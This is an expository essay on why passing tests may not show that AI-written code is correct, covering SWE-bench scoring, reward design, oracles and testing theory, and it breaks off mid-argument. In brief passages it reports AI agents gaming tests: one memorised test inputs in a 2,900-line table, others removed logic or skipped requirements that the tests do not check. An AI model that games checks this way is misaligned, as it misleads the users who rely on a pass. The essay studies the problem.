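# What a passing test suite shows when the task specification is ill-defined

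## Programs, tests and specifications

A test suite is a finite collection of automatic checks on a computer program. Each check runs the program on a chosen input or through a chosen scenario and compares its behavior with the expected behavior. Programmers have used test suites for decades to catch mistakes before users do. In the 2020s, test suites also became the main signal for training, steering and grading AI models that write code. Someone describes a task in a few lines of English, a model writes a program, and the suite runs. If every check passes, that person usually concludes that the program is correct.

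A passing test suite may not show that a program is correct, even when no AI is involved. The suite covers only a few of the possible inputs, which are often unlimited in number, and a few lines of English may not settle what the program should do with the rest. AI models add a further difficulty. Developers train them to pass tests and let them retry until they do, so a pass may result as much from the number of attempts as from the quality of the program.

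### What a test consists of

A program's *specification* is a statement of what the program should do. It can be a formula, but the specifications people give to AI models are mostly sentences, bug reports or a few pages of prose. A specification is *ill-defined* if it is incomplete, ambiguous, contradictory or mistaken, so that it does not determine which programs are correct. *Intent* is what the person who set the task wanted, whether or not the specification includes it.

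*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of research on the subject, divides a test into four parts: an input, the program, the program's output, and the *oracle*, which is whatever decides whether that output is right. The review's example is a function that identifies leap years. Every fourth year is a leap year, except for century years that are not multiples of 400. If the function returns "false" for 1900, it is right, but only someone who knows the rule or has looked up 1900 can confirm that. Choosing an input and running the program is usually easy, but knowing whether the output is right is hard.

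Most often a programmer works out the answer beforehand and stores it in the test. Sometimes the oracle compares the new program's output with that of a *reference solution*, a human-written program that people already trust. Sometimes a person looks at the output and judges it. In all three cases, the verdict can be no more reliable than someone's understanding of the task.

People also differ in their understanding of what a program should do. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) requires an oracle only to supply the expected result, pass or fail, for a given test on a given version of a program, not to describe everything the program should do. The paper rejects the common assumption that each piece of software has one true oracle, since one engineer's or user's oracle may differ from another's, but it then assumes agreement so that it can state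 its definitions. That assumption is harmless for the leap-year function, because the calendar rule is public and complete, but it is a substantial one for much of what people ask of coding models.

A test suite can give two kinds of misleading result. A *false pass* occurs when an incorrect program passes. A *false failure* occurs when a program fails although it is correct or agrees with a reasonable reading of the specification.

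### How SWE-bench scores a program

Much of the evidence about coding models comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) and benchmarks derived from it. *SWE-bench* contains 2,294 tasks built from the history of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and edit code together. Users of these projects report bugs and request features in short posts called issues. To resolve an issue, a programmer submits a proposed set of edits, called a pull request, which the project's maintainers merge if they approve it. Jimenez and colleagues started from about 90,000 pull requests and looked for merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They split each of these into two patches, which are files listing the lines to add and remove. One patch contains the new tests, and the other, called the "gold patch", contains the changes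 to the program and serves as the task's reference solution.

They then ran the tests without the gold patch and again with it. A test that fails the first time and passes the second is a *fail-to-pass* test, which checks the change that the issue asks for. A test that passes both times is a *pass-to-pass* test, or regression test, which checks that the rest of the program still works. The scoring excludes any test that fails with the gold patch, whether or not it passed before. The gold patch, which a human wrote, therefore passes its own task, and every other fix has to match it on whatever the remaining tests check.

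The model receives the issue text and the project's whole code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests or the gold patch. After the model produces a patch, the scoring script takes a clean copy of the repository, adds the tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. The task counts as resolved only if all the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests pass. A missing test counts as a failure, and a patch that does not apply scores zero. A model's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves. In 2023 the best score was 1.96%.

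The median task has an issue text of 140 words, a repository of nearly 1,900 files and a gold patch of about 15 lines. It has 51 pass-to-pass tests and a single fail-to-pass test, so typically only one test checks whether a patch does what the user asked for.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of a good test. The company hired 93 software developers to screen the benchmark's tasks and published 500 that passed. In one of these, a user of the algebra package SymPy reports that the function kernS crashes on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The added test calls kernS on exactly that text and checks that it returns the right expression. Reviewers found nothing wrong with the issue or the test, but a patch that handled only this string as a special case and still crashed on similar ones would also pass the added test.

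When OpenAI explained the scoring, it inferred correctness directly from a pass, writing that if the fail-to-pass tests pass, "this means the edit solves the issue". Partly because of faulty tests, OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on the 500 tasks (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026) and withdrawn its recommendation of a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*).

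### How test results steer a model

SWE-bench uses tests only at the end, to grade the programs. Developers also use tests to improve programs during training, when choosing among attempts, and during revision.

Training with tests usually means reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025. For writing code from a description and for resolving issues in a repository, it recommends running the program against tests as the primary reward wherever tests exist. It recommends alternatives, such as similarity to a human-written solution or a trained model's rating of the code, only as supplements.

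Turning a suite into a number takes a choice. Suppose a suite has m tests, and write o₁, o₂, …, oₘ for the results, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The rule that Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, call the "standard recipe" multiplies them:

reward = o₁ × o₂ × … × oₘ

One failure makes the whole product zero, so an attempt earns 1 for passing everything and 0 otherwise. The obvious softer rule is the pass rate:

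reward = (o₁ + o₂ + … + oₘ) / m

The pass rate gives credit for partial success, but it can also reward a patch that fixes nothing. The median SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so a patch that makes no changes passes 51 of 52 tests and scores 0.98. Xu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model under each rule. Under the plain pass rate, its performance collapsed early in the run. Under the all-or-nothing rule, its success rate per attempt rose from 26.0% to 34.6% on the 500 screened SWE-bench tasks, which it had not trained on. Their own rule groups tests that pass and fail on the same attempts, and gives more weight to groups that fewer kinds of attempt pass. With that rule, the success rate reached 38.3%. Training on tests can therefore improve performance on other tasks, and how much depends a good deal on how the designer combines the test results.

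Developers can also use tests as a filter, without changing the model, by asking for many programs and keeping one that passes. The idea goes back at least to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the HumanEval benchmark of short Python exercises. When the researchers drew 100 programs per exercise from one of their models, at least one was correct for 77.5% of the exercises. They counted a program as correct if it passed the exercise's unit tests, and work of this kind often defines correctness that way.

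Where no tests exist, the model can write them. In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026), a model writes N candidate programs, then writes M tests for each candidate after seeing that candidate. Every candidate runs on all N × M tests, and the one that passes the most is selected. According to the paper, this is worth doing only if most of the tests are correct and they separate good candidates from bad ones. When two programs pass the same number of tests, the pass count gives no basis for choosing between them.

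The last use of tests is feedback during revision. A coding agent, a model that can open files and run commands on its own, runs the tests, reads the error messages, edits the program and runs the tests again. OpenAI advertised this when it launched its agent Codex in 2025, writing in *Introducing Codex* that the underlying model "can iteratively run tests until it receives a passing result". The loop can be long. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents inside an outer search that repeatedly sent the program back for more work. Some versions of the search carried forward the draft that had passed the most tests so far.

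Developers often combine these methods. CodeMonkeys, a system from Stanford, writes ten candidate patches for each SWE-bench issue, each with its own test, and revises them over at most eight rounds. It keeps the three patches that pass the most tests, and the model writes further tests to choose among them. Running it on all of SWE-bench Verified cost about 2,300 US dollars. An *optimised model* is one whose training, or whose search for a particular answer, was guided by test results.

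Because tests now steer so much of what models do, it matters who can see them. *Visible* tests are those that the model can read, run or receive results from while it works. *Hidden* tests are tests of the same task that neither the model nor the procedure choosing its answer can use. The literature uses these terms more loosely. Xu and colleagues call their reward tests "hidden" because the agent cannot read them, but the agent is rewarded on their results, so after enough training it has had a lot of indirect contact with them. Zhao and colleagues use "held-out tests" to mean hidden tests in the strict sense. *Held-out tasks* are separate tasks, kept out of training and tuning, on which developers score the finished model.

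### One task, one test, four programs

*DevIntent* (Haing, Vidra and Setty, 2026), a study of requirements that developers have in mind but don't write down, includes the task "Return the unique elements in a list" and a test that requires the program to return [-2, 4, 6] when given [-2, 4, 4, 6, 6]. The four programs below pass this single test.

The order-keeping program goes through the list and keeps the first occurrence of each value. The sorting program removes repeats and sorts the remaining values in ascending order. The adjacent-only program drops each value that equals the one just before it. The lookup program has a one-entry table that maps the tested list to its answer, and it returns nothing for any other list.

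| Program | Output on [-2, 4, 4, 6, 6], the tested list | Output on [3, 1, 3], an untested list |
|---|---|---|
| Order-keeping | [-2, 4, 6] | [3, 1] |
| Sorting | [-2, 4, 6] | [1, 3] |
| Adjacent-only | [-2, 4, 6] | [3, 1, 3] |
| Lookup | [-2, 4, 6] | no answer |

The tested list is already in ascending order, so preserving its order and sorting it give the same result. Its equal values are adjacent, so comparing neighbours is enough to find them. The list [3, 1, 3] has neither property, and the four programs return four different results on it.

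The test rules out the reading of "unique" as "occurring exactly once", because a program written that way would return [-2] for the tested list and fail. It does not distinguish between readings that give the same output for that list.

Two of the four programs are false passes, because they are wrong under any reading of the task. The adjacent-only program returns a list with 3 in it twice. The Unix command uniq works the same way, which is why people normally sort its input first. The lookup program has no answer for an ordinary list. One of the agents that Zhao and colleagues studied produced a similar program when asked to build a compiler, with a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

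Given [3, 1, 3], the order-keeping program returns [3, 1] and the sorting program returns [1, 3]. The task text doesn't specify an order, so both programs are *admissible*, meaning that each agrees with at least one reasonable reading of the specification. At most one of them can be right for a person who cares about the order. If that person wanted a sorted list and added a second test requiring [1, 3], the order-keeping program would fail it without contradicting the text, which would be a false failure.

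None of the uses of test results described above distinguishes the four programs. As a training reward, the single test gives each of them 1. As a filter, it keeps all four. An agent that revises its code until the test passes will stop at whichever one it writes first. Yet the person who set the task sees only a passing test, and will run the program on lists like [3, 1, 3]. How strongly does the pass suggest that the program will do what it should on those lists, and how much weaker is that evidence if the program came from training, filtering or revision aimed at passing the test?

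## What "correct" means when the specification is ill-defined

A program can be correct only relative to a standard. The glossary of software terms from IEEE (1990), an engineers' professional association, defines correctness in three ways: being free from faults in specification, design and implementation; meeting specified requirements; or meeting users' needs and expectations, "whether specified or not". The software-quality company Squoring reproduces the same definitions from a later international standard. When users need something other than what was specified, a program can be correct under the second definition and incorrect under the third.

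A specification is one such standard, but only because people treat it as one. *A logical framework to model software development by multiple agents* (2022) quotes the philosopher of computer science Raymond Turner, for whom a text becomes a specification when it has "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". Programmers normally revise a program that disagrees with its specification, whereas scientists revise a theory that disagrees with the world. But the same paper notes that specifications can be mistaken or unrealistic, and that people then revise the specification instead. To do so, they must be judging it by some further standard.

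### Four faults in a specification

Meyer (1985) listed seven "sins of the specifier", which are flaws in written requirements. Some, such as noise (words that carry no relevant information), mostly make a text harder to read. Silence, ambiguity and contradiction can leave it open which programs are correct.

*Silence* occurs when the specification doesn't cover some feature of the problem. For example, "Return the unique elements in a list" doesn't specify the order of the result.

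A specification is *ambiguous* when part of it has at least two possible meanings. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, give the example of an instruction to "remove duplicate occurrences" from a list of integers. Given [1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5], a program that drops every repeated number returns [1, 3, 5], while one that keeps one copy of each returns [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. They count a requirement as ambiguous only if two plausible interpretations give different outputs on at least one input. When they asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, for five programs per task, 14% of the pairs of programs gave different test results under the original wording and 28% under deliberately ambiguous wording.

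*Contradiction* occurs when parts of a specification define the same feature in incompatible ways. *The Formal Picnic approach to requirements* (Meyer, 2018) discusses a small problem by the computer scientist Peter Naur that has this fault for some inputs. The program has to split a text into lines. It may break lines only at blanks or existing line breaks, it must fill each line as far as possible, and no line may exceed a maximum length. If the maximum is 10 characters and the text contains the 13-character word "specification", no output satisfies the rules, because the word doesn't fit on a line and the program may not split it.

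The testing experts John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart had pointed out that Naur's text did not deal with overlong words, and they wrote a replacement four times as long. Their version still had six of the seven faults, according to *On formalism in specifications* (2016), a summary of Meyer's original paper. Meyer wrote his own version by expressing the problem in mathematics and translating that back into English. It is about twice as long as Naur's and requires the program, when it meets an overlong word, to produce the output up to the point where the line is full and report an error.

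The remaining fault is *plain error*. "A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4" is complete, clear and consistent, but it is wrong about 1900, which was not a leap year. Finding the error requires knowledge of the calendar beyond what the sentence provides. Most programming tasks have no such public rule to check against. Lahiri (2026) concludes in *Intent Formalization* that the user is the only oracle for whether a specification is right.

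Several different programs can satisfy a specification that is silent or ambiguous on some point. If the specification contradicts itself, no program can satisfy it on the affected inputs unless a reader decides which rule to drop. If it is clear but wrong, the set of programs that satisfy it is definite, but those programs don't do what was intended.

### Text, intent and acceptance

A user who asks whether a program is correct may have any of three standards in mind.

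"Correct" can mean that a program agrees with the text of the specification. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) defines this in a way that allows several right answers. Each test input x has a set Y of valid outputs, and the program's output must be in Y. For example, if the task is to return the unique elements of [3, 1, 3], both [3, 1] and [1, 3] are in Y.

"Correct" can also mean that a program agrees with the author's intent. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) models intent as a set of programs, and a program is correct if and only if it belongs to the set. Intent is a set because there are usually many ways to achieve the same thing, and because people will tolerate behavior they did not ask for.

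The last standard is acceptance by competent readers or users, which software maintainers apply when they review a patch. *tl;dr* (2024) argues that "fitness for intended purpose" is a better goal than formal correctness. How good a program has to be then depends on where people will use it, how closely they will watch it and what happens if it fails.

These standards often agree, so people seldom say which one they mean. For a case where they disagree, suppose that the person who asked for the unique elements wanted them in ascending order but forgot to write that down. Suppose also that the running example has a fifth program, the list-wiping program, which returns the right elements in ascending order but empties the user's original list.

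| Program | Agrees with the text | Agrees with the author's intent | Competent programmers would accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-keeping | yes | no | yes |
| Sorting | yes | yes | yes |
| List-wiping | yes | only if the author doesn't mind losing the list | no |
| Adjacent-only | no | no | no |
| Lookup | no | no | no |

The order-keeping program is a good solution to the task as written, but it isn't what the requester wanted. The list-wiping program meets every requirement in the text, yet most programmers would still reject it. A program can also violate the text and be correct by the other standards. For example, a program that handles 1900 correctly violates the faulty leap-year sentence above, but nearly everyone would prefer it.

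### Admissible programs and the programs that pass

If a specification has several reasonable readings, each reading r has its own set C(r) of programs that are right on that reading. The admissible programs are those in at least one of these sets:

A = C(r₁) ∪ C(r₂) ∪ C(r₃) ∪ …

The programs that pass a test suite form a set P, which need not be the same as A. A program in P but outside A is a false pass by any standard consistent with the text, and a program in A but outside P is a false failure.

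With the single test from the running example, P contains the lookup and adjacent-only programs, which are not admissible. Programs that interpret "unique" as "occurring exactly once" fail the test. If that reading is reasonable, some admissible programs are therefore missing from P, and P and A overlap without either containing the other. But if the author provides the test along with the sentence, the test becomes part of the specification and rules out that reading. P then contains all of A as well as the inadmissible programs.

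It is harder for P to be narrower than A. If the author adds a second test, requiring [1, 3] for [3, 1, 3], a lookup program can pass by adding a second entry to its table. When the possible inputs are unlimited, a wrong program with a large enough table can pass any finite list of input-output checks. P can be narrower only if the tests cover every possible input, or if the check examines more than outputs. For a leap-year function that accepts only the years 1900 to 2100, 201 tests would catch every wrong program. If those tests also required the answers "yes" and "no" when the text specified no format, they would reject some correct programs too.

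*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, compares a real test oracle with a "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer. The real oracle is *sound* if it accepts only what the ground truth accepts, and *complete* if it accepts everything the ground truth accepts. The paper adds that nobody can know the ground truth except in trivial cases. An ill-defined specification also gives each reasonable reading its own ground truth, so a suite can be sound for one reading and unsound for another.

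Yang and colleagues' benchmark has this problem. Their ambiguous wordings are supposed to allow at least two interpretations, but they graded every program with the tests for the original one. The share of programs that passed fell by an average of 7.2 percentage points across the models they tried. Some of that drop presumably comes from admissible programs that followed another interpretation.

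An easy way to find out whether A contains programs that behave differently is to have the task done twice. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) recommends giving the specification to two engineers, or two independent models, and comparing the visible behavior of their programs. If the behavior differs, the specification is ambiguous. Agreement is weaker evidence that the specification is clear, because two models can share a reading the author didn't intend.

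### An experiment on unstated intent

That happened often in *DevIntent* (August 2026), the source of the running example. Haing and colleagues took 49 problems from HumanEval+, a version of the HumanEval exercises with more tests. For each problem they wrote a full description, then removed some of its constraints to get a vaguer one. Each problem had one "stated" test, which checked only what remained in the vague description, and one to three hidden tests, which checked the removed constraints. In the running example, only the full description requires ascending order, and the hidden test requires the output [-2, 0, 3, 5] for the input [-2, 0, 5, 3, 5, 0, 3].

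Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each wrote five programs per problem from the vague description. (According to the method section, the models also saw the stated test, but the prompt template in the appendix contains only the description.) Sonnet's programs passed the stated test 94.3% of the time, and GPT-4.1's passed 92.7% of the time. The Intent Violation Rate is the share of these passing programs that failed at least one hidden test, calculated for each problem and then averaged over the problems. It was 54.5% for Sonnet and 63.5% for GPT-4.1. With so few problems, the uncertainty is large (about 40% to 68% for Sonnet and 50% to 77% for GPT-4.1), so the study does not show that either model is better.

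The results for individual problems are more informative than the averages. For 45 of the 47 problems that counted for Sonnet, and 42 of 46 for GPT-4.1, either every passing program violated the author's intent or none did. The two models also failed on largely the same problems. On roughly two dozen, no passing program from either model met all the hidden constraints. Haing and colleagues infer that the violations are systematic and not sampling noise, which seems right, though it is less clear that the models are at fault.

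In HumanEval/161, the vague description asks for a program that swaps the case of each letter and leaves other characters unchanged. The stated test requires "#A@c" for the input "#a@C". The researchers removed the constraint that a string with no letters should be reversed, so the hidden test requires "4321" for "1234". All ten programs passed the stated test and failed the hidden one. I can't see how a careful human programmer would have done any better.

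The text requires "1234", because it specifies that the program leaves non-letters unchanged. The original exercise has been public since 2021, so a model could in principle have remembered the missing rule, but nothing in the task points to that rule.

A program that misses the rule is wrong by the author's intent but correct by the text, which the author's intended program would contradict. Competent users would also judge by the text, and one who asked for swapped case and got "4321" back would report a bug. Similarly, the vague description of HumanEval/88 asks for a sorted copy of a list, and the removed constraint is that the order should be descending if the first and last elements have an even sum.

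*TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, offers a rough rule for such cases. If most models meet an unstated requirement, readers can infer it, and a program that misses it is at fault. Otherwise, the prompt is at fault. By this rule, most of the violations in *DevIntent* are faults in the prompts, as expected, since the researchers made the prompts by deleting information. The rule can excuse too much, though. *TestJack* notes that agents may recognise a requirement but skip it, since training on tests gives no credit for behavior that the tests don't check.

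A low violation rate doesn't show that a model understood the author's intent. HumanEval/25 asks for the prime factors of a number, and its hidden constraint is that they be in ascending order. Every program met this constraint, but the usual way of finding prime factors produces them in that order anyway.

The study has other limits, most of which Haing and colleagues acknowledge. One person decided what each problem was intended to ask, and 11 of the 49 problems needed repairs before the experiment, some because the stated test checked a constraint that the text no longer contained. A user who wanted a sorted list and got an unsorted one still has the wrong program, even though it passes the test, regardless of these limits or who is to blame.

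### Whether there is a fact to be right about

In HumanEval/161, the author had at least decided on a rule. Often the author hasn't, as when someone asks for the unique elements of a list without thinking about their order. A sceptic can use such cases to argue against treating a pass as evidence of correctness at all.

The argument is that a test result can be evidence for a claim only if the claim is true or false. "This program is correct" is true or false only if some standard settles what the program should do. An ill-defined specification does not settle it, and neither does the author's intent if the author never considered the matter. Asking the author afterwards doesn't help, because an author who sees [3, 1] is making a new decision rather than reporting an earlier one. There is then no fact about whether the program is correct, so passing the tests can't be evidence that it is.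 Barr and colleagues allow for a similar view, in which human judges are the final oracle and correctness becomes "a subjective human assessment".

The sceptic is right that until somebody decides the order of the list, no test can show whether [3, 1] or [1, 3] is the correct output. An author who writes a test requiring [1, 3] is making that decision, so the test sets the standard as well as checking the program against it.

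But a specification that leaves some cases unsettled can still settle others. Meyer found that the rules in Naur's problem have no solution if and only if the text contains a word longer than the maximum line. For every other text, the rules are consistent, and a program that loses a word or makes a line too long is wrong.

The running example works the same way, though the boundary is less clear. The adjacent-only program can leave a value in the list twice, which is wrong whether the author wanted ascending order, wanted the original order or never thought about order. Philosophers have made a similar point about vague words. There may be no exact number of hairs at which a person stops being bald, but a person with no hair is bald wherever one draws the line. Some failures can be recognized with hardly any specification. Barr and colleagues describe *implicit* oracles, which detect obvious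 faults such as a crash.

When a specification is ill-defined, a program can be right on every reasonable reading, wrong on every reasonable reading, or right on some and wrong on others. Whether a program is wrong on every reasonable reading is a factual question, and passing the test suite can be evidence about it.

A lot depends on the word "reasonable", and people will disagree about it. Yang and colleagues give the wording "Sort the list and return the unique elements in it" as an example of ambiguity, because "it" could refer to the original list. On that interpretation, the program sorts the list, discards the sorted copy and returns the unique elements in no particular order. Many programmers would not call that reasonable. But the lookup program is wrong whether or not this interpretation counts as reasonable.

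How much the sceptic's point matters in practice depends on how many of the inputs people care about are ones for which the specification doesn't settle the correct output. In Naur's problem these may be a handful of very long words, while in the unique-elements task they are almost every list that isn't already in order.

### A task that the original program settles

Some tasks leave almost no cases unsettled. In matching decompilation, programmers try to write source code that compiles to a byte-for-byte copy of an existing program, usually an old video game. The original program defines correct behavior in every case, including its bugs. TechSpot's October 2026 article *Decompilation on Steroids* attributes much of AI agents' recent success at this work to its "unambiguous pass or fail".

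Correctness can be undefined even when the original is available for comparison. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes a three-month project in which AI agents rebuilt a first-person shooter. After a month the agents had covered about 80% of the game. It started, displayed its menu and loaded maps, and the code was readable, but much of it did the wrong thing. Agents had invented some logic and removed other logic that they judged unnecessary, and a reviewing agent let many of these changes through. "We never properly defined 'correctness'", Heumann writes. The team wanted a faithful copy, but also bug fixes and a version that would run on other systems, so a departure from the original, such as removing a bug, could be a mistake or an improvement depending on the goal.

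The team then put modernisation aside and adopted an automatic check. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* from 2009 and reports that a script compares each rebuilt function with the original byte by byte, with separate checks for references whose addresses differ between the two versions. By October 2026, 99% of the functions were present and 83% matched.

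*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) shows how much the meaning of "correct" depends on whether the original program is the standard. In the study, AI agents rebuilt common utility programs from their manuals without looking at or running the existing versions. The researchers counted a program as correct if it implemented the manual, even if its output differed from the original's. Even these well-established manuals had gaps and ambiguities.

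The byte comparison is stricter than most users need. Different machine code can do the same job, so some of the unmatched functions may behave exactly as the originals do, and the set of programs that pass is narrower than the set that behave correctly. But a match covers inputs that nobody has tried, because identical machine code does the same thing on all of them, whereas an ordinary test covers only the input it runs.

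## The assumptions that extend a pass to untested cases

In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the best-known objection to reading a pass as proof. He considered a hardware circuit that multiplied pairs of 27-bit integers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of these multiplications in its working life, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so it had to be right on all of them. Dijkstra concluded that testing "can be used to show the presence of bugs ...".

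Faster hardware has cut the time required. A machine that checked a billion products a second would finish in about seven months, and a thousand such machines would need five hours. For pairs of 64-bit integers, though, the thousand machines would need about 10¹⁹ years, and the lists in the running example have no maximum length, so they can't all be tested.

Dijkstra's remark, usually quoted without its context, was about testing a mechanism as a black box, and he recommended taking the mechanism's structure into account. Someone who knows how the circuit multiplies may have good reason to think that it handles one pair of numbers much like another. A finite number of tests can then support a conclusion about untested pairs, but only as far as that assumption about the circuit is true.

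### Hypotheses, tests and an oracle

Bernot, in *Testing Against Formal Specifications*, makes such assumptions explicit, in a framework developed around 1990 in joint work with Marie-Claude Gaudel and Bruno Marre. A *testing context* has three parts: a set H of hypotheses about the program, a set T of tests, and an oracle O. A good context satisfies

H + success of T according to O ⇔ correctness

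A program is correct if and only if it satisfies the hypotheses and passes the tests. A correct program therefore never fails the tests.

The fewer the tests, the stronger the hypotheses have to be. At one extreme, which Bernot calls the "lazy example", there are no tests and the hypothesis is that the program is correct. At the other extreme, the tests cover every possible input and almost no hypotheses are needed. Some always remain, even for a mathematical proof, which has to assume something about the inputs the program will receive. Bernot gives the example of factorial programs that people have proved correct but that accept negative numbers and then run forever.

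Practical testing lies between these extremes and relies on two kinds of hypothesis. A *regularity hypothesis* extends results from small inputs to large ones, for example by assuming that a program that is right on every list up to some length is right on every list. Under a *uniformity hypothesis*, a program that is right on one member of a class of inputs is right on all of them. Bernot concedes that both may seem unreasonable, but argues that testers make them anyway without saying so.

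### Which programs break the uniformity hypothesis

The test in the running example requires [-2, 4, 6] for the list [-2, 4, 4, 6, 6]. To conclude anything about another list, a tester has to put both lists in one class and assume that the program handles them alike.

Suppose the class is all lists already in ascending order. In such lists, equal values are always adjacent and sorting changes nothing, so the order-keeping, sorting and adjacent-only programs are right on every one. For these three programs, the pass extends to the whole class. The lookup program breaks the hypothesis because it has no answer for [1, 1, 2].

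If the class is all lists of integers, the hypothesis is also false for the adjacent-only program, which returns [3, 1, 3] unchanged. Whether it holds for the order-keeping program depends on what the person who set the task wanted.

| Program | Lists in ascending order | All lists, if any output order is right | All lists, if only ascending output is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-keeping | holds | holds | broken |
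| Sorting | holds | holds | holds |
| Adjacent-only | holds | broken | broken |
| Lookup | broken | broken | broken |

If only the original order is right, the order-keeping and sorting programs swap entries in the last column. A uniformity hypothesis is a claim about where a program is right, so it is also ill-defined wherever the specification doesn't define the right output.

A tester who doubts that one test can represent a large class of inputs can split the class. *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing* (Bougé, 1985) credits this idea to Elaine Weyuker and Thomas Ostrand, who proposed dividing the inputs into parts so that the program is either right on every input in a part or wrong on every one, and then testing one input from each part. If one part is the lists whose repeated values are not adjacent, a test on [3, 1, 3] exposes the adjacent-only program. The lookup program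 can still pass, however many parts the tester chooses, if its table is extended to include the tested inputs.

Evidence for the hypothesis must therefore come from outside the test run. Anyone who reads the lookup program's code will reject the hypothesis. Knowing how the author works can also help, and most testers rely on this when they haven't read the code. Cengarle and Haeberer argue in *A formal approach to specification-based black-box testing* that, without some assumption that extends a pass to untested cases, a successful test shows only that the test succeeded. This is too strict if a weaker assumption can make correctness more probable without establishing it, but even then some assumption is necessary.

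### Reliable and valid criteria

John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart, who rewrote Naur's line-splitting problem, had earlier asked when a passing test could show that a program has no errors. In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), they considered the rule a tester uses to choose tests, which they called a criterion. For example, a criterion could be "any one list" or "any one list in ascending order".

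A criterion is *reliable* for a program if all the test sets that satisfy it give the same result. It is *valid* if, whenever the program is wrong on some input, at least one test set that satisfies the criterion fails. If a criterion has both properties and one test set that satisfies it passes, the program is correct. Every other test set that satisfies the criterion would also pass, because the criterion is reliable, and at least one would fail if the program had an error, because the criterion is valid.

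The adjacent-only program shows that a criterion can be reliable or valid without being both. The program passes on every ascending list, so the criterion "any one list in ascending order" is reliable for it but not valid. The criterion "any one list" is valid because [3, 1, 3] exposes the error, but it isn't reliable because the program passes on [-2, 4, 4, 6, 6].

According to Zhu, Hall and May's 1997 survey, *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, Weyuker and Ostrand pointed out in 1980 that every criterion has at least one of the two properties for any given program. If a criterion isn't valid, no test set that satisfies it ever fails, so the results are all the same, which is the other property. The survey also cites William Howden's 1976 result that no computable criterion has both. Bougé concludes that testing in this strict sense is a special kind of proof. A computer can run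 the tests, but someone still has to prove that the criterion is good enough.

When the specification is ill-defined, the same criterion can be good enough on one reading and not on another. For the order-keeping program, "any one list" is both reliable and valid if any output order is right. If only ascending output is right, the criterion is unreliable, since the program passes on some lists and fails on others. Goodenough and Gerhart expected their analysis to help with faulty specifications, arguing that defining reliable tests also helps in checking the specification. A tester who groups lists into classes will soon come to lists that aren't in ascending order and have to ask what the output should be.

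### The oracle assumption

All of this assumes an oracle that can judge each output. Weyuker called this the oracle assumption and argued in 1982 that it often fails in practice. Some programs are written to compute an answer that nobody knows yet, and others produce more output than anyone can check.

Even a complete formal specification may not supply an oracle. Bernot's example is a stack, a store in which the last item added ("pushed") is the first one removed ("popped"). The obvious way to check whether two stacks are equal without seeing inside them is to compare their heights, then repeatedly read and pop the top item of each. Bernot wrote a faulty program that reports the wrong top item only when exactly one push has followed the latest pop. The comparison never pushes anything, so the two stacks appear equal. But after 0 is pushed onto both, the top item is 0 on one and 2 on the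 other. The method works only if the program already behaves more or less like a stack, which is what the tester was trying to find out.

An ill-defined specification causes a different problem, because the right answer may not exist yet. Barr and colleagues define an oracle as a partial function, so it may give no verdict on some behavior. An oracle based only on the text of the task could leave the order of the unique elements undecided, but a stored answer has to fix one order. A program that returns the elements in another acceptable order then fails the test, and such false failures break the right-to-left half of Bernot's equation. Barr and colleagues add that practitioners write test plans but often no specification. In such projects the stored answers may be the only precise record of what the program should do, including on points their author never considered.

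### Competent programmers and coupled errors

Few programmers state a uniformity hypothesis before testing. Many rely instead on a belief about whoever wrote the program. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues limit their theory to programs written by a competent programmer with a good understanding of the task, and call other programs "pathological". They assume that such a competent programmer's program, if wrong, is "close" to a correct one. Testing researchers call this the *competent programmer hypothesis*.

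*Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) proposes a companion idea, the *coupling effect*, which holds that tests that uncover simple errors in many cases also uncover much more complex ones.

A competent programmer might write the order-keeping program with a loop that stops one item too soon. The last item of the tested list is a repeat, so the faulty program still returns [-2, 4, 6] and passes. A list that ends in a new value, such as [3, 1, 2], would expose the fault. If a suite catches small slips like this, the coupling effect gives a reason to expect it to catch most combinations of slips and most larger errors too. A competent author's wrong program is only a few slips away from a correct one, so a program that passes such a suite is unlikely to be wrong. Mutation testing, which plants small faults in a program to see whether the tests catch them, depends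 on this reasoning.

*A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021) examined whether repeated small changes of the usual kinds could recreate real bugs. The hypothesis that programmers write nearly correct code seemed to be true, but the usual changes could not reliably reproduce the bugs, mainly because they do not add new function calls or blocks of code. Fixing a nearly correct program therefore often takes more than correcting one symbol.

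### Programs found by optimising against the tests

The competent programmer hypothesis and the coupling effect date from a time when people wrote the programs. Extending them to a program produced by training, filtering or revision aimed at passing the tests requires several separate assumptions.

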